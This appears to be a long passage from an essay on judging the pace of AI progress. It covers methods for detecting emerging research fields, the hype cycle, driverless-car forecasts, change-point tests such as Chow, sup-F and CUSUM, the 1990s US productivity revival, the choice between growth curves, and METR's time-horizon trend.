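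- Radical novelty: the technology works on a different basic principle or serves a new purpose. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and became radically new again when people used it for telegraphy, voice and eventually Wi-Fi.
- Relatively fast growth: it grows faster than other technologies in the same field.
- Coherence: a community forms around it, and it stays separate from the fields it came from.
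- Prominent impact: it could change the whole economy, or at least one area such as the diagnosis of a disease.
- Uncertainty and ambiguity: most of the impact is still to come, and people disagree about what the technology is for.

These attributes don't peak at the same time. Rotolo and colleagues describe an early phase in which novelty is high but growth is slow or hasn't begun. By the time papers and patents multiply, the novelty is already fading. Methods that count papers therefore tend to find a field late, and no count can measure an impact that hasn't happened yet.

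One of the first quantitative methods, which Yoon published in 2012 and applied to web news, gives each keyword two scores. Griol-Barres and colleagues restate the formulas:

visibility = (TF / N) × (1 − w(n − j))

diffusion = (DF / N) × (1 − w(n − j))

TF is the number of times the word occurs in period j, DF is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the number of documents in that period. n is the number of periods, and w is a weight of 0.05 that makes recent periods count for more. If a word occurs 40 times in the latest year's 1,000 papers, its visibility is 0.04. Its diffusion is 0.01 if ten papers contain it, and 0.001 if only one does.

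The method then classifies each word by how common it is and how fast its scores have grown. A fast-growing word is a candidate weak signal if it is rare and a strong signal if it is common. The time weight rises from 0.8 to 1 over five yearly periods, so a word with a constant share of the literature appears to grow by almost 6% a year. This doesn't affect the ranking of words, but it inflates their measured growth rates.

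In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) used citation links to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities, each working on a narrow problem. They then predicted which communities would increase their share of the world's papers by more than 8% a year over three years. Their predictions relied mainly on how recently a community had reached its highest share and how new its papers and references were.

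### What tests of these methods found

*BERTrend* (2024) noted that the field had no agreed test data or measures for judging weak-signal detection. Several tests have appeared since. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tested public methods on biomedical papers. Each method picked 20 topics a year for six years, 120 in all. A pick succeeded if the topic's yearly number of papers tripled within three years and reached at least 100. Only 1.4% of all topics met both conditions.

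| How the topics were picked | Succeeded | Shrank by 30% or more |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest simple growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Burst detection identifies when documents in a stream start appearing at a higher rate than normal. It did far better than chance, although more than 60% of its picks failed to take off. Picking the fastest-growing topics found twelve times as many successes as chance, but also more than four times as many topics that went on to shrink. Some of the shrinking topics probably belonged to the wave of COVID-19 papers. Gracia's company has developed a competing detector, which gives the author a reason to make public methods look weak, but the contrast between the two growth methods doesn't depend on that incentive.

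Klavans and colleagues judged their predictions by the standard of three-day storm forecasts, which are right about one time in three and predict about half of the storms that occur. Their predictions met that standard in six of nine fields, and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines. About 4% of the communities with at least 20 papers a year grew fast enough to count, so a forecast that just meets the standard has a likelihood ratio of about 11.

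Momentum explains much of that success. Among the larger communities in 2013, 18% of those whose share of world papers was at its highest so far went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 1% of the rest. When the researchers included communities with fewer than 20 papers a year, the predictions fell short of the standard in every year. A community with five papers needs only two more three years later to count as exceptional, so chance has a large effect on which small communities qualify.

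The most relevant test for AI is weaker. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) set four warning signs using conference papers from 2017 to 2021 and checked them against 2023 to 2025. Of 223 topics, 30 took off. The signs had flagged 19 of those 30, but also 52 of the 193 that did not. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, hardly better than that of the imaginary signals in the example above, and a flag raises a topic's chance of taking off from 13.5% to 27%. The signs now flag five topics for 2026 to 2028, including agentic AI and world models. If flagged topics took off at the same rate as before, one or two of the five would do so.

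Requiring agreement seems to help. In a study of articles on hydrogen technology, *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026) found that stricter agreement thresholds kept fewer articles but predicted better. However, waiting for agreement takes time, and *C-Unseen* (2026) points out that a correct detection is of no practical use if it comes just before everyone else notices.

### How vocabulary misleads

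Any method that counts words can mistake a change of language for a change in research. Gracia found a medical index term that was attached to 1,411 papers on the day librarians created it. The science was old, but a program that looks for new terms would have treated it as new. A single event can also produce several new terms, which such a program would count as several discoveries. Abbreviations can cause errors because they often have more than one meaning. "SOF" can mean sofosbuvir, a hepatitis drug, or a fluid for growing embryos. In one early set of 34 papers supposedly about the drug, 26 were about something else.

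The opposite error happens when researchers rename a field as it matures. To avoid this, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, traced 66 early signals of AI topics partly through citations to the original papers, whatever later papers called the idea. They then asked seven AI systems to find these signals using only evidence from before 2024. The best system scored 10.1% on a measure that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the signals it found. The systems mostly produced plausible ideas that were too broad, off topic or only close to the right answer.

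A method that looks for emerging terms can miss a field when papers split its name into separate words. *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning* (2022) reports that its method flagged the word "hazard" in research on hypersonic flight but missed "glider" until it was already a strong signal. Engineers had been developing hypersonic gliders since the early 2000s. The method may have missed the word because papers on these gliders also used the separate words "boost" and "glide".

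The number of papers using a keyword can take years to rise after a major advance, as it did with language models. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but Khanbayov and Kurban counted fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Some of the later rise is probably relabelling, because people who work on translation or summarisation now often use a language model. Some also comes from the growth of the conferences, which published 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share of papers would have more than doubled its count.

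Some of the most important AI research never reaches these databases. *WISDOM* (2024), a text-mining study of underwater sensors, acknowledges that its method misses confidential or proprietary projects. The problem is larger in AI, where leading companies keep many of their training methods secret.

New research directions take off whether AI progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down, because even steady progress requires new methods to replace exhausted ones. Even a perfect detector of new fields would therefore not show whether the pace had changed. For example, the number of papers on diffusion models, a way of generating images, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. The increase shows that more researchers worked on these models, but not whether image generators improved faster than before. A popular new direction is weak evidence of a change of pace, with a likelihood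 ratio close to 1, unless such directions are arriving more often than they used to or bringing larger gains.

### The hype cycle

Many people interpret bursts of announcements using the hype cycle, a curve from the consultancy Gartner. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) describes how expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into disappointment and then recover. If technologies reliably followed this curve, we could expect a setback after a period of excitement, and success after the setback.

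There is little evidence that technologies follow the model. The blogger Gerard objects that it isn't based on empirical studies and leaves out technologies that don't fit it. In his view, supporters of failed technologies like the model because it makes their success look inevitable. This is an opinion piece, but the objection is sound, because a curve drawn only from technologies that survived will always show a recovery.

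Publication data give a rough check on the hype cycle. Klavans and colleagues found that 31% of research communities at their highest share of world papers set a new high the next year, without a slump. Among communities that had peaked more than five years earlier, only 3.9% set a new high the next year. Publication share is not the same as expectations, and some communities may recover later, but a slump seems to be neither necessary for growth nor a good sign of a comeback. The claim that AI is at the peak of the hype cycle therefore describes the current mood and is almost no help in predicting what happens next.

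### Driverless cars

In the 2010s, car and technology companies announced launch dates for driverless cars and missed them by years. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service in 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but neither happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was so struck by the excitement that he began making his own dated forecasts on January 1, 2018 (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*).

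These dates had likelihood ratios close to 1, because a company that wanted to attract investors and engineers had good reason to name an early date whether or not its cars were nearly ready. Once one company did, its competitors came under pressure to follow, so similar dates from several companies were not independent estimates.

The sceptics' vindication was also short-lived, because one company's failure was poor evidence about the whole technology. After the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the doubters as "ultimately validated" and quoted a warning from Brooks that another AI winter might come soon. General Motors closed Cruise, the early leader, in December 2024. But Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reported that Google's Waymo was running the leading driverless taxi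 service in the United States, with Amazon's Zoox a distant second.

The companies also delivered something different from what they promised. Brooks notes that "self-driving" originally meant any car that needed no driver, on board or remote, including a family's own car. It now usually means a taxi service, and people still help the cars. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

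Brooks treats the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and wider economic change as separate. A launch date is mostly evidence about hype, but a paying passenger in a driverless car is strong evidence about deployment.

### The "wall" of late 2024

The same standards apply to claims that progress has stopped. In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger training runs. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled, though measured progress was speeding up at the time.

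The reports may well have been right about those training runs. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, and reasoning models improved by a different method. Disappointing results from one method would have produced the same headlines whether or not another method was taking over, so the headlines were weak evidence of a general slowdown. The three stories also came out within days of one another and concerned the same few companies, so counting them as independent signals would have been a mistake.

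Talk of a slowdown continued through 2025. Yet according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), the longest time horizon on METR's measure rose from 41 minutes at the end of 2024 to 2 hours and 53 minutes for the best model METR had tested a year later. That is about a fourfold increase, compared with 3.4-fold on METR's long-run trend. Transformer suggests that most people missed it because chatbots were already good enough for ordinary questions, and the largest gains were in coding agents, which few of them used. "It feels the same to me" would have been a common reaction whether or not progress had slowed, so it too has a ratio near 1.

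### Early claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can rarely check the work behind an announcement, but Anthropic was able to check its own staff's claims about Claude Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, several people said that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, it was harder to say who deserved the credit once the full timeline was known.

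Anthropic acknowledges that the follow-up was biased. It examined only positive claims and did not look for contributions that staff had overlooked, so it was much more likely to lower estimates of the model's contributions than to raise them. Anthropic also had an interest in finding small contributions, because they supported its conclusion that the model was below a risk threshold in its safety policy. Still, technically skilled staff who worked with the model every day had overstated what it had done. An outsider who reads a similar claim in a launch post should assume that something real probably happened, but wait for the full history before judging how large it was or how much credit the AI deserves.

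## Telling a change of pace from noise

Announcements are weak evidence about the pace of progress, but a long enough series of measurements can be strong evidence. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 15 points a year. A new model appears every two months, and the models' scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The index then starts rising by 30 points a year. In the easiest case, an analyst already knows the old trend and the date of the change, and only has to decide whether the slope is different.

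On average, the first model after the change lies 2.5 points above the old line, the second 5 points and the third 7.5. If t is the time since the change in years and d is a model's distance above the old line, the analyst can calculate:

estimated change in slope = Σ(t × d) / Σt²

standard error = 3 / √(Σt²)

The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's chance error. Later releases count for more in the estimate because the gap has had longer to grow. The true change is 15 points a year, and the more standard errors that equals, the easier it is to tell from noise.

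| Releases since the change | Standard error (points a year) | Average distance from zero, in standard errors | Chance of passing 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 88% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.6 | over 99% |

The usual threshold for detecting a change is 1.96 standard errors, because noise alone exceeds it only 5% of the time. Even a doubling of speed will almost never pass that threshold after one release. It will pass roughly half the time after two releases, and usually after three, six months in. The same figures apply if progress stops altogether, since that also changes the slope by 15 points a year, so two disappointing releases are no better evidence of a stall than two excellent ones are of an acceleration.

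In practice, analysts also have to estimate the old trend. If they have only 12 earlier releases to estimate it from, the average distance after three new releases is 2.1 standard errors instead of 3.1, and it doesn't exceed 3 until the fifth new release.

### A date chosen in advance

The standard test for a change at a known date comes from a 1960 paper by the economist Gregory Chow. To apply it to the index, an analyst lists how much each model gained on the one before. The analyst then compares two descriptions of the list: a single average gain for the whole period, and separate averages before and after the date. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better than chance would explain. van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, gives the statistic as:

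W = T × (S − S₀ − S₁) / (S₀ + S₁)

T is the number of observations, and S is the sum of squared errors around the single average. S₀ and S₁ are the sums around the two separate averages. Suppose there are 60 gains, S is 360, and S₀ + S₁ is 324. W is then 60 × 36 / 324, or about 6.7. If nothing had changed, W would exceed 3.8 about 5% of the time and 6.7 about 1% of the time, so this looks like good evidence of a change.

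### A date chosen after seeing the data

That 1% is correct only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the data. Someone who tests the date where a chart seems to bend has, in effect, tried all the other dates too. In a long series, an analyst who tests every date in the middle 70% and keeps the one with the highest W will get a W above 3.8 about 40% of the time when nothing has changed.

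Choosing a date because of a historical event doesn't necessarily make the choice independent of the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists "know" slowed growth in many countries. They know it because growth slowed afterwards, so they have already used the data to choose the date. Similarly, the arrival of reasoning models is a good independent reason to test whether AI progress changed pace in September 2024, but few people would be testing that date if progress had not seemed faster afterwards.

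Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, challenged the claim that the trend in US output broke after the Second World War. Once Christiano allowed for how economists had picked the date of the break, the evidence did not justify giving up the assumption of an unbroken trend.

The solution is to search openly and demand stronger evidence. In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic for every possible date and using the largest value, but nobody knew how large it would get by chance. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the theory for this kind of test, now often called the sup-F test. For a change in a single average, the largest W has to exceed about 8.7 instead of 3.8, or 2.9 standard errors instead of about 2, so the invented result of 6.7 would fail. Tests on the slope of a trend line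 need separate tables of thresholds.

The sup-F test works badly for recent dates, which are the ones people most want to test. With only a few observations after a candidate date, a couple of lucky ones can produce a huge W. Researchers therefore usually exclude candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the series. In a five-year series, that means the test doesn't consider any date in the most recent nine months. Van Norden simulated 54 years of monthly data with no change in them. A test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them about 6% of the time with the usual exclusion, and almost 9% of the time when it excluded only 5% at each end.

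A series may also change pace more than once. The Bai–Perron method, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998, finds the best set of dates for one break, two breaks and so on, and tests whether each extra break improves the fit by more than chance would. It has the same problem with recent dates. A positive result from any of these tests doesn't prove a sudden break, because fitting a straight line to a smooth curve will also give a positive result.

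In 2003, Andrews published a different test for recent changes. It compares the size of the latest errors with the size of earlier errors in the series, so it can work with a handful of new observations. But it assumes the amount of noise has stayed the same, so a noisier period can look like a change of pace. Van Norden simulated how quickly this test would detect a change in Canadian productivity growth, which averaged 1.4% a year. The test needed about six quarters of data to have an even chance of detecting a doubling in growth, and about five years to have the same chance of detecting a 50% rise.

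### Data that arrive one at a time

Someone who follows AI releases can test for a change of pace with every new model, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each release. If they announce a change whenever a model lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from the trend, they have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm over five years and 30 releases.

The CUSUM method, short for "cumulative sum", is designed for this situation. It keeps a running total of surprises:

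new total = old total + z − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

Here z is how far the latest model lies above the old trend, in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 each time makes the total drift back to zero while the old trend continues. An alarm goes off when the total passes a chosen threshold. In the invented example, the average values of z after the doubling are 0.83, 1.67, 2.5 and 3.33, so the total rises to 0.33, 1.5, 3.5 and 6.3.

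With a threshold of 3, noise alone sets off a false alarm about once in 118 releases, or once every 20 years. With a threshold of 5, it does so about once every 155 years. But the higher threshold also takes longer to detect a real change. With average surprises, the doubling is detected at the third release with the lower threshold and at the fourth with the higher one. The difference is larger for a smaller change. If the index speeds up from 15 points a year to 20, the total passes 3 at the sixth release, after a year, and 5 at the eighth, after 16 months. No threshold minimises both false alarms and detection delay, so the right one depends on how much harm waiting would do.

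Economists' own CUSUM test, from a 1975 paper, adds up a regression's forecast errors. Hansen notes that it was popular until theorists showed it mainly detects changes in the level of a series. It is therefore a poor choice for finding a change in slope.

### Correlated errors and record-setting models

All the figures for the invented index assume that each model's error is independent of the previous one's. In real scores the errors are often correlated, for example because one company builds several releases on the same base model. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring releases and halves with each further release, an analyst who ignores it will report that the doubling is 3.1 standard errors from zero after three releases, when it is actually 2.4.

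A change of pace takes far longer to detect if progress resembles the random walk that Farmer and Lafond found in technology costs. If each release adds a lasting random shock of 3 points, the analyst needs 14 releases to reach 3.1 standard errors. That takes more than two years instead of six months.

Correlation also increases false alarms. *Is There a Trend Break in US GNP* used simulations in which wars and depressions temporarily pushed output off its trend without changing the trend. A widely used test often wrongly classified these temporary movements as permanent breaks.

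Many charts of AI progress show only models that set a record, which favors lucky scores. The record therefore tends to rise when more models compete, even if they are no better on average. With a scatter of 3 points, the best of two similar models scores 1.7 points above their average, and the best of ten scores 4.6 points above it. If the number of models competing at any one time rose from two to ten, the record would rise by an extra 2.9 points, equal to more than two months of progress at the old pace, even though the average model was no better than expected. Stalls are also hard to identify on such a chart. After an exceptionally lucky record, no new points appear until other models catch up, and the gap looks the same as the start of a real slowdown.

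### The productivity revival of the 1990s

The best-documented real case of this problem is American labour productivity, or output per hour. It grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, then by 1.5% a year until 1995, when growth returned to about 3%. That last change doubled the growth rate, as in the invented index, but the data were much noisier. Kahn and Rich note in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, November 2006) that in 43% of quarters since 1947, annualised growth had been either above 5% or below zero.

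Between 1974 and 1995, the standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth was about 3 percentage points. With that much noise, a rise of 1.5 points in the average rate would take 16 quarters to reach two standard errors, even for an economist who knew the old rate and the date of the change. A change at the end of 1995 should therefore have become clear around the end of 1999. Opinion did shift at about that time. Van Norden quotes a later review of the period by Federal Reserve economists, who found that professional estimates of long-run productivity growth barely moved until 1999 and then "shot up dramatically in 2000".

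Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was a prominent doubter who in 1998 was still writing about the failure of productivity to accelerate. By 2000 he accepted that productivity growth had revived. But productivity usually grows faster in a boom, so he estimated how much of the rise was due to the business cycle and subtracted it. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions*, Gordon (2000) found no faster trend in the 88% of the private economy outside durable manufacturing, which includes the making of computers.

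The weak point of this argument was the subtraction of cyclical growth. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, observe that an economist needs an estimate of the trend to work out how far the economy is above it. Gordon assumed that the trend had not accelerated, but five years of productivity data were also consistent with a faster trend. If he had assumed a faster one, he would have found a smaller boom and subtracted less.

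Other economists tried to find out where the growth had come from, using a method called growth accounting. Simplified a little, it splits the growth of output per hour into three parts:

growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + growth in workers' skills + growth in total factor productivity

α is capital's share of costs, so if it is one third, 3% more equipment per hour of work adds one percentage point to output per hour. Total factor productivity is whatever growth remains after measured inputs, and economists often treat it as a rough measure of technological progress. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two thirds of the speed-up to information technology, through greater use of it across the economy and faster efficiency gains in making computers. The same method had found only a modest effect through the early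 1990s, so it was not bound to give this answer. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, credited a rise of nearly two percentage points in total output growth to rapid investment, a surge in hours worked and faster growth in total factor productivity.

These results were closer to Gordon's than the debate suggested, since Gordon also gave much of the credit to computer manufacturing and to other industries' investment in computers. The main disagreement was over how much of the rise would last, which growth accounting couldn't settle because it divides up growth that has already happened.

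Formal tests for a break were rare. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied them to monthly data on durable manufacturing and found a change in the mid-1990s. He had looked for breaks quite close to the end of the series, and van Norden's simulations put the probability of such a result by chance at about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 600. That is still strong evidence, but only for the one sector where Gordon had already accepted a real acceleration.

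### When the past changes

Economists also had to work with changing figures, because statistical agencies revise their estimates for years as better information comes in. Van Norden cites research that found that revisions to US data in 1998 and late 1999 were important in changing estimates of the trend.

For Canada, he repeated his tests on the figures as Statistics Canada published them each quarter from 1990 to 2009. He found strong and persistent evidence of a change in early 1999, but all of it disappeared when the agency revised its output figures in May 2002. More often, revisions created evidence of a change where there had been none. Revisions to growth rates varied at least 65% as much as the first estimates. The revised figures could therefore show a different trend from the one people had argued about at the time.

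### How long a better method would have taken

Kahn and Rich looked for a faster way to detect the change. In their model, the economy is in one of two growth regimes, high or low, and can switch between them. Nobody observes the regime directly, so each quarter the model updates the probability of being in the high-growth regime, just as a likelihood ratio updates the odds after an announcement. They later put the two trend rates at 2.9% and 1.3% a year. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points around its trend, a strong quarter with 4% growth multiplies the odds of the high regime by only about 1.4.

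To get more information from each quarter's data, they added two series that, according to economic theory, should follow the same long-run trend as productivity: hourly pay and consumption per hour worked, both adjusted for inflation. They also used total hours worked to separate the business cycle from the trend. Adding pay and consumption made a large difference. With productivity and hours alone, the estimated probability of being in the high-growth regime was still around 50% after six years of fast growth.

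With all the series and data up to the end of 1998, the probability was 69%. It passed 90% in the first quarter of 1999 and 95% at the end of that year. The 2003 calculation used revised data. Kahn and Rich later used the figures available each August, and the probability still rose distinctly in 1998 and was almost as high by 1999 as it looked in hindsight.

They describe this as detection within two years, but that is generous, because they count from 1997, the year their model gives for the switch. If the change came at the end of 1995, the usual date, detection took more than three years. They also built the model after the event, knowing that growth had risen to roughly its earlier rate. Van Norden objects that the model treats any change in trend as a return to the pattern of the 1960s, which is a strong assumption.

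The extra speed came with more false alarms. The real-time probability of a return to high growth reached 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992. With hindsight, all three fell to 10% or less. Most false alarms came during recoveries from recessions, when productivity really was growing faster and it was too early to know whether that would last.

### The end of the fast growth

By 2003 Gordon had changed his mind. He wrote that his earlier position had been defensible on the data of the time, but that the soaring productivity of 2002 and 2003 refuted it. Productivity growth then slowed almost immediately. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, used the Bai–Perron method to date the slowdown to the end of 2003 on one measure of output and early 2006 on another. On the same two measures, the faster growth began in 1997 and 1995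 respectively, so even in hindsight its start and end dates are each uncertain by about two years.

In mid-2005 Kahn and Rich's model began to show a rising probability of low productivity growth. Revised pay figures then reversed most of the rise. In a November 2006 article, Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and put the probability of low growth at less than 5%. But the warning had been right. In *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, Kahn and Rich (2011) report that in the summer of 2007, mainly because of another revision, the model suddenly gave a high probability that low growth had begun in 2004.

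Even then, the answer kept changing. Productivity appeared to grow by more than 6% in 2009, and by June 2011 the probability of low growth was back to about 40%. Two months later, weak new figures and further revisions raised it to 90%. On the revised data, productivity had grown by 1.65% a year since 2004, compared with 3.2% over the eight years before. It had taken seven years to become reasonably sure that productivity growth had roughly halved.

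The acceleration had been real. Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 recession and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. This suggests that computers had given productivity a large boost for eight or nine years, after which growth returned to normal. Tests for a change point couldn't have shown in 2000 that the boost would end, because they only detect changes that have already happened. After the slowdown had begun, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected that productivity would grow by around 2.5% a year for the next decade, only moderately slower than before. But *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017) reports that average annual productivity growth in the business sector was 1.9 percentage points lower from 2004 to 2015 than from 1995 to 2004.

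## Choosing between growth curves

Change-point tests check for a bend between two straight lines, but the most dramatic claims about AI concern the shape of the whole curve: that growth is exponential, faster than exponential, or logistic and soon to level off. Early data are rarely enough to tell these curves apart, because the curves diverge slowly at first.

Suppose again that the best AI model can do one-hour tasks today. The table compares three futures. In the last column, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

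| Time from now | Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | Exponential, doubling every seven months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 years | 26 hours | 35 hours | 116 hours |
| 4 years | 54 hours | 116 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 5 years | 79 hours | 380 hours | 360,000 hours |

The shrinking doubling times are 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on. They add up to 70 months, so the formula reaches infinity less than a year after the last row.

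Current measurements are much too rough to distinguish a path that reaches 11 hours after two years from one that reaches 16. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, which implies a standard error of a little over half a doubling. To see a curve bend, an analyst needs at least three measurements, say one today and one at the end of each year. On the faster path, the second year's gain exceeds the first year's by 0.4 of a doubling, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 doublings. Testing more models helps, but METR tests them all on the same tasks, so a mistake about the longest tasks shifts the estimates for all the strongest models together.

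### How to score a curve

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. Information criteria correct for this by charging for each constant that the analyst estimates from the data. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is, apart from a constant:

BIC = n × ln(MSE) + k × ln(n)

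Here n is the number of observations, MSE is the average squared distance between the data and the fitted curve, and k is the number of estimated constants. The best choice is the curve with the lowest BIC. With 15 models (n = 15), an extra constant adds ln(15), or 2.7, to the BIC, so it has to reduce the MSE by about 17% to offset that increase. The Akaike criterion adds 2 per constant instead of ln(n), which lowers the required reduction to about 12%.

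Analysts can use such a criterion to rank any number of candidates (Epoch AI once compared eight curves), but only if they fit every curve to the same data on the same scale. It also measures a curve's fit only to the data already collected. The logistic and exponential curves in the table would score almost the same after two years, although only the logistic curve has a ceiling.

Expanding-window validation compares growth curves by how well they forecast data they were not fitted to. The analyst fits each curve to, say, the first eight models and forecasts the ninth, then fits it to the first nine and forecasts the tenth, and continues to the end of the data. The best curve has the smallest average forecast error. An overfitted formula, like the combined cost formula that Nagy and colleagues tested, produces large forecast errors.

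*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, uses a simpler version with a single split. It fits METR's trend only to frontier models released before coding agents took off, then compares the forecasts with the results of later models. According to the study, a good match cannot validate the curve's future path. A curve that predicts the next model well may still be badly wrong five years ahead, because small differences in shape grow over time.

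### Infinite population in November 2026

A formula can even pass a test on later data and then fail completely. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula for the world's population in the journal *Science*:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. They had fitted the formula to estimates covering about two thousand years. The formula is almost a simple hyperbola, and it reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

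For 1975, 15 years after publication, the formula gives 3.6 billion people. The real population was about 4.1 billion, so it had grown even faster than the formula predicted. An analyst who checked it then would have found little reason to expect a slowdown. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the real figure was about 6.2 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when the real figure was just under 8 billion. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

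The formula fitted so well because for most of history it described a real process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) reports the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. A population whose growth rate is proportional to its size follows a hyperbola.

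The last link in that loop broke. As people became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception, they had fewer children, even though they could have fed more. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. No one could have used two thousand years of population totals to predict when this would happen.

The formula had to fail by November 2025, when it required the population to double in six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. It actually failed decades earlier.

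### METR's exponential fit

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR fits an exponential to its time horizons. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when only the left side of a logistic curve is visible, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

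*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, gave a doubling time of about seven months. It also reported that growth from 2023 to 2025 matched the rate for the whole period to within 11%, which supported a single exponential. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and tested 14 of the models again. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the line started:

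| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure combines new estimates with old ones for models from before 2023. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

Faster-than-exponential growth would make doubling times shrink as the starting date moves later. So would a single change of slope around 2024. A lucky run of recent models might also have this effect, especially since people chose to look at 2024 after seeing that progress had been fast. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day doubling time, which is based on only a few frontier models.

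The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. With the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, because the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and that for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. Part of any bend may also come from the scale itself, since Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps on METR's chart are not equally difficult.

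Errors in the human working times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for people's failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing the doubling time. The check could not rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than measured.

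News reports now quote a doubling time of about four months, which is METR's figure for models since 2023. In November 2026 METR published a new version of the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

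### Scoring the trend on later models

The January doubling times can be tested on two later models. The forecasts below start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late November 2025 and extend each trend to the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 in early February and Claude Mythos Preview in early April.

| Trend | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196-day doubling | 7 hours | 9 hours |
| 131-day doubling | 8 hours | 11 hours |
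| 89-day doubling | 9 hours | 15 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours | roughly 16 hours |

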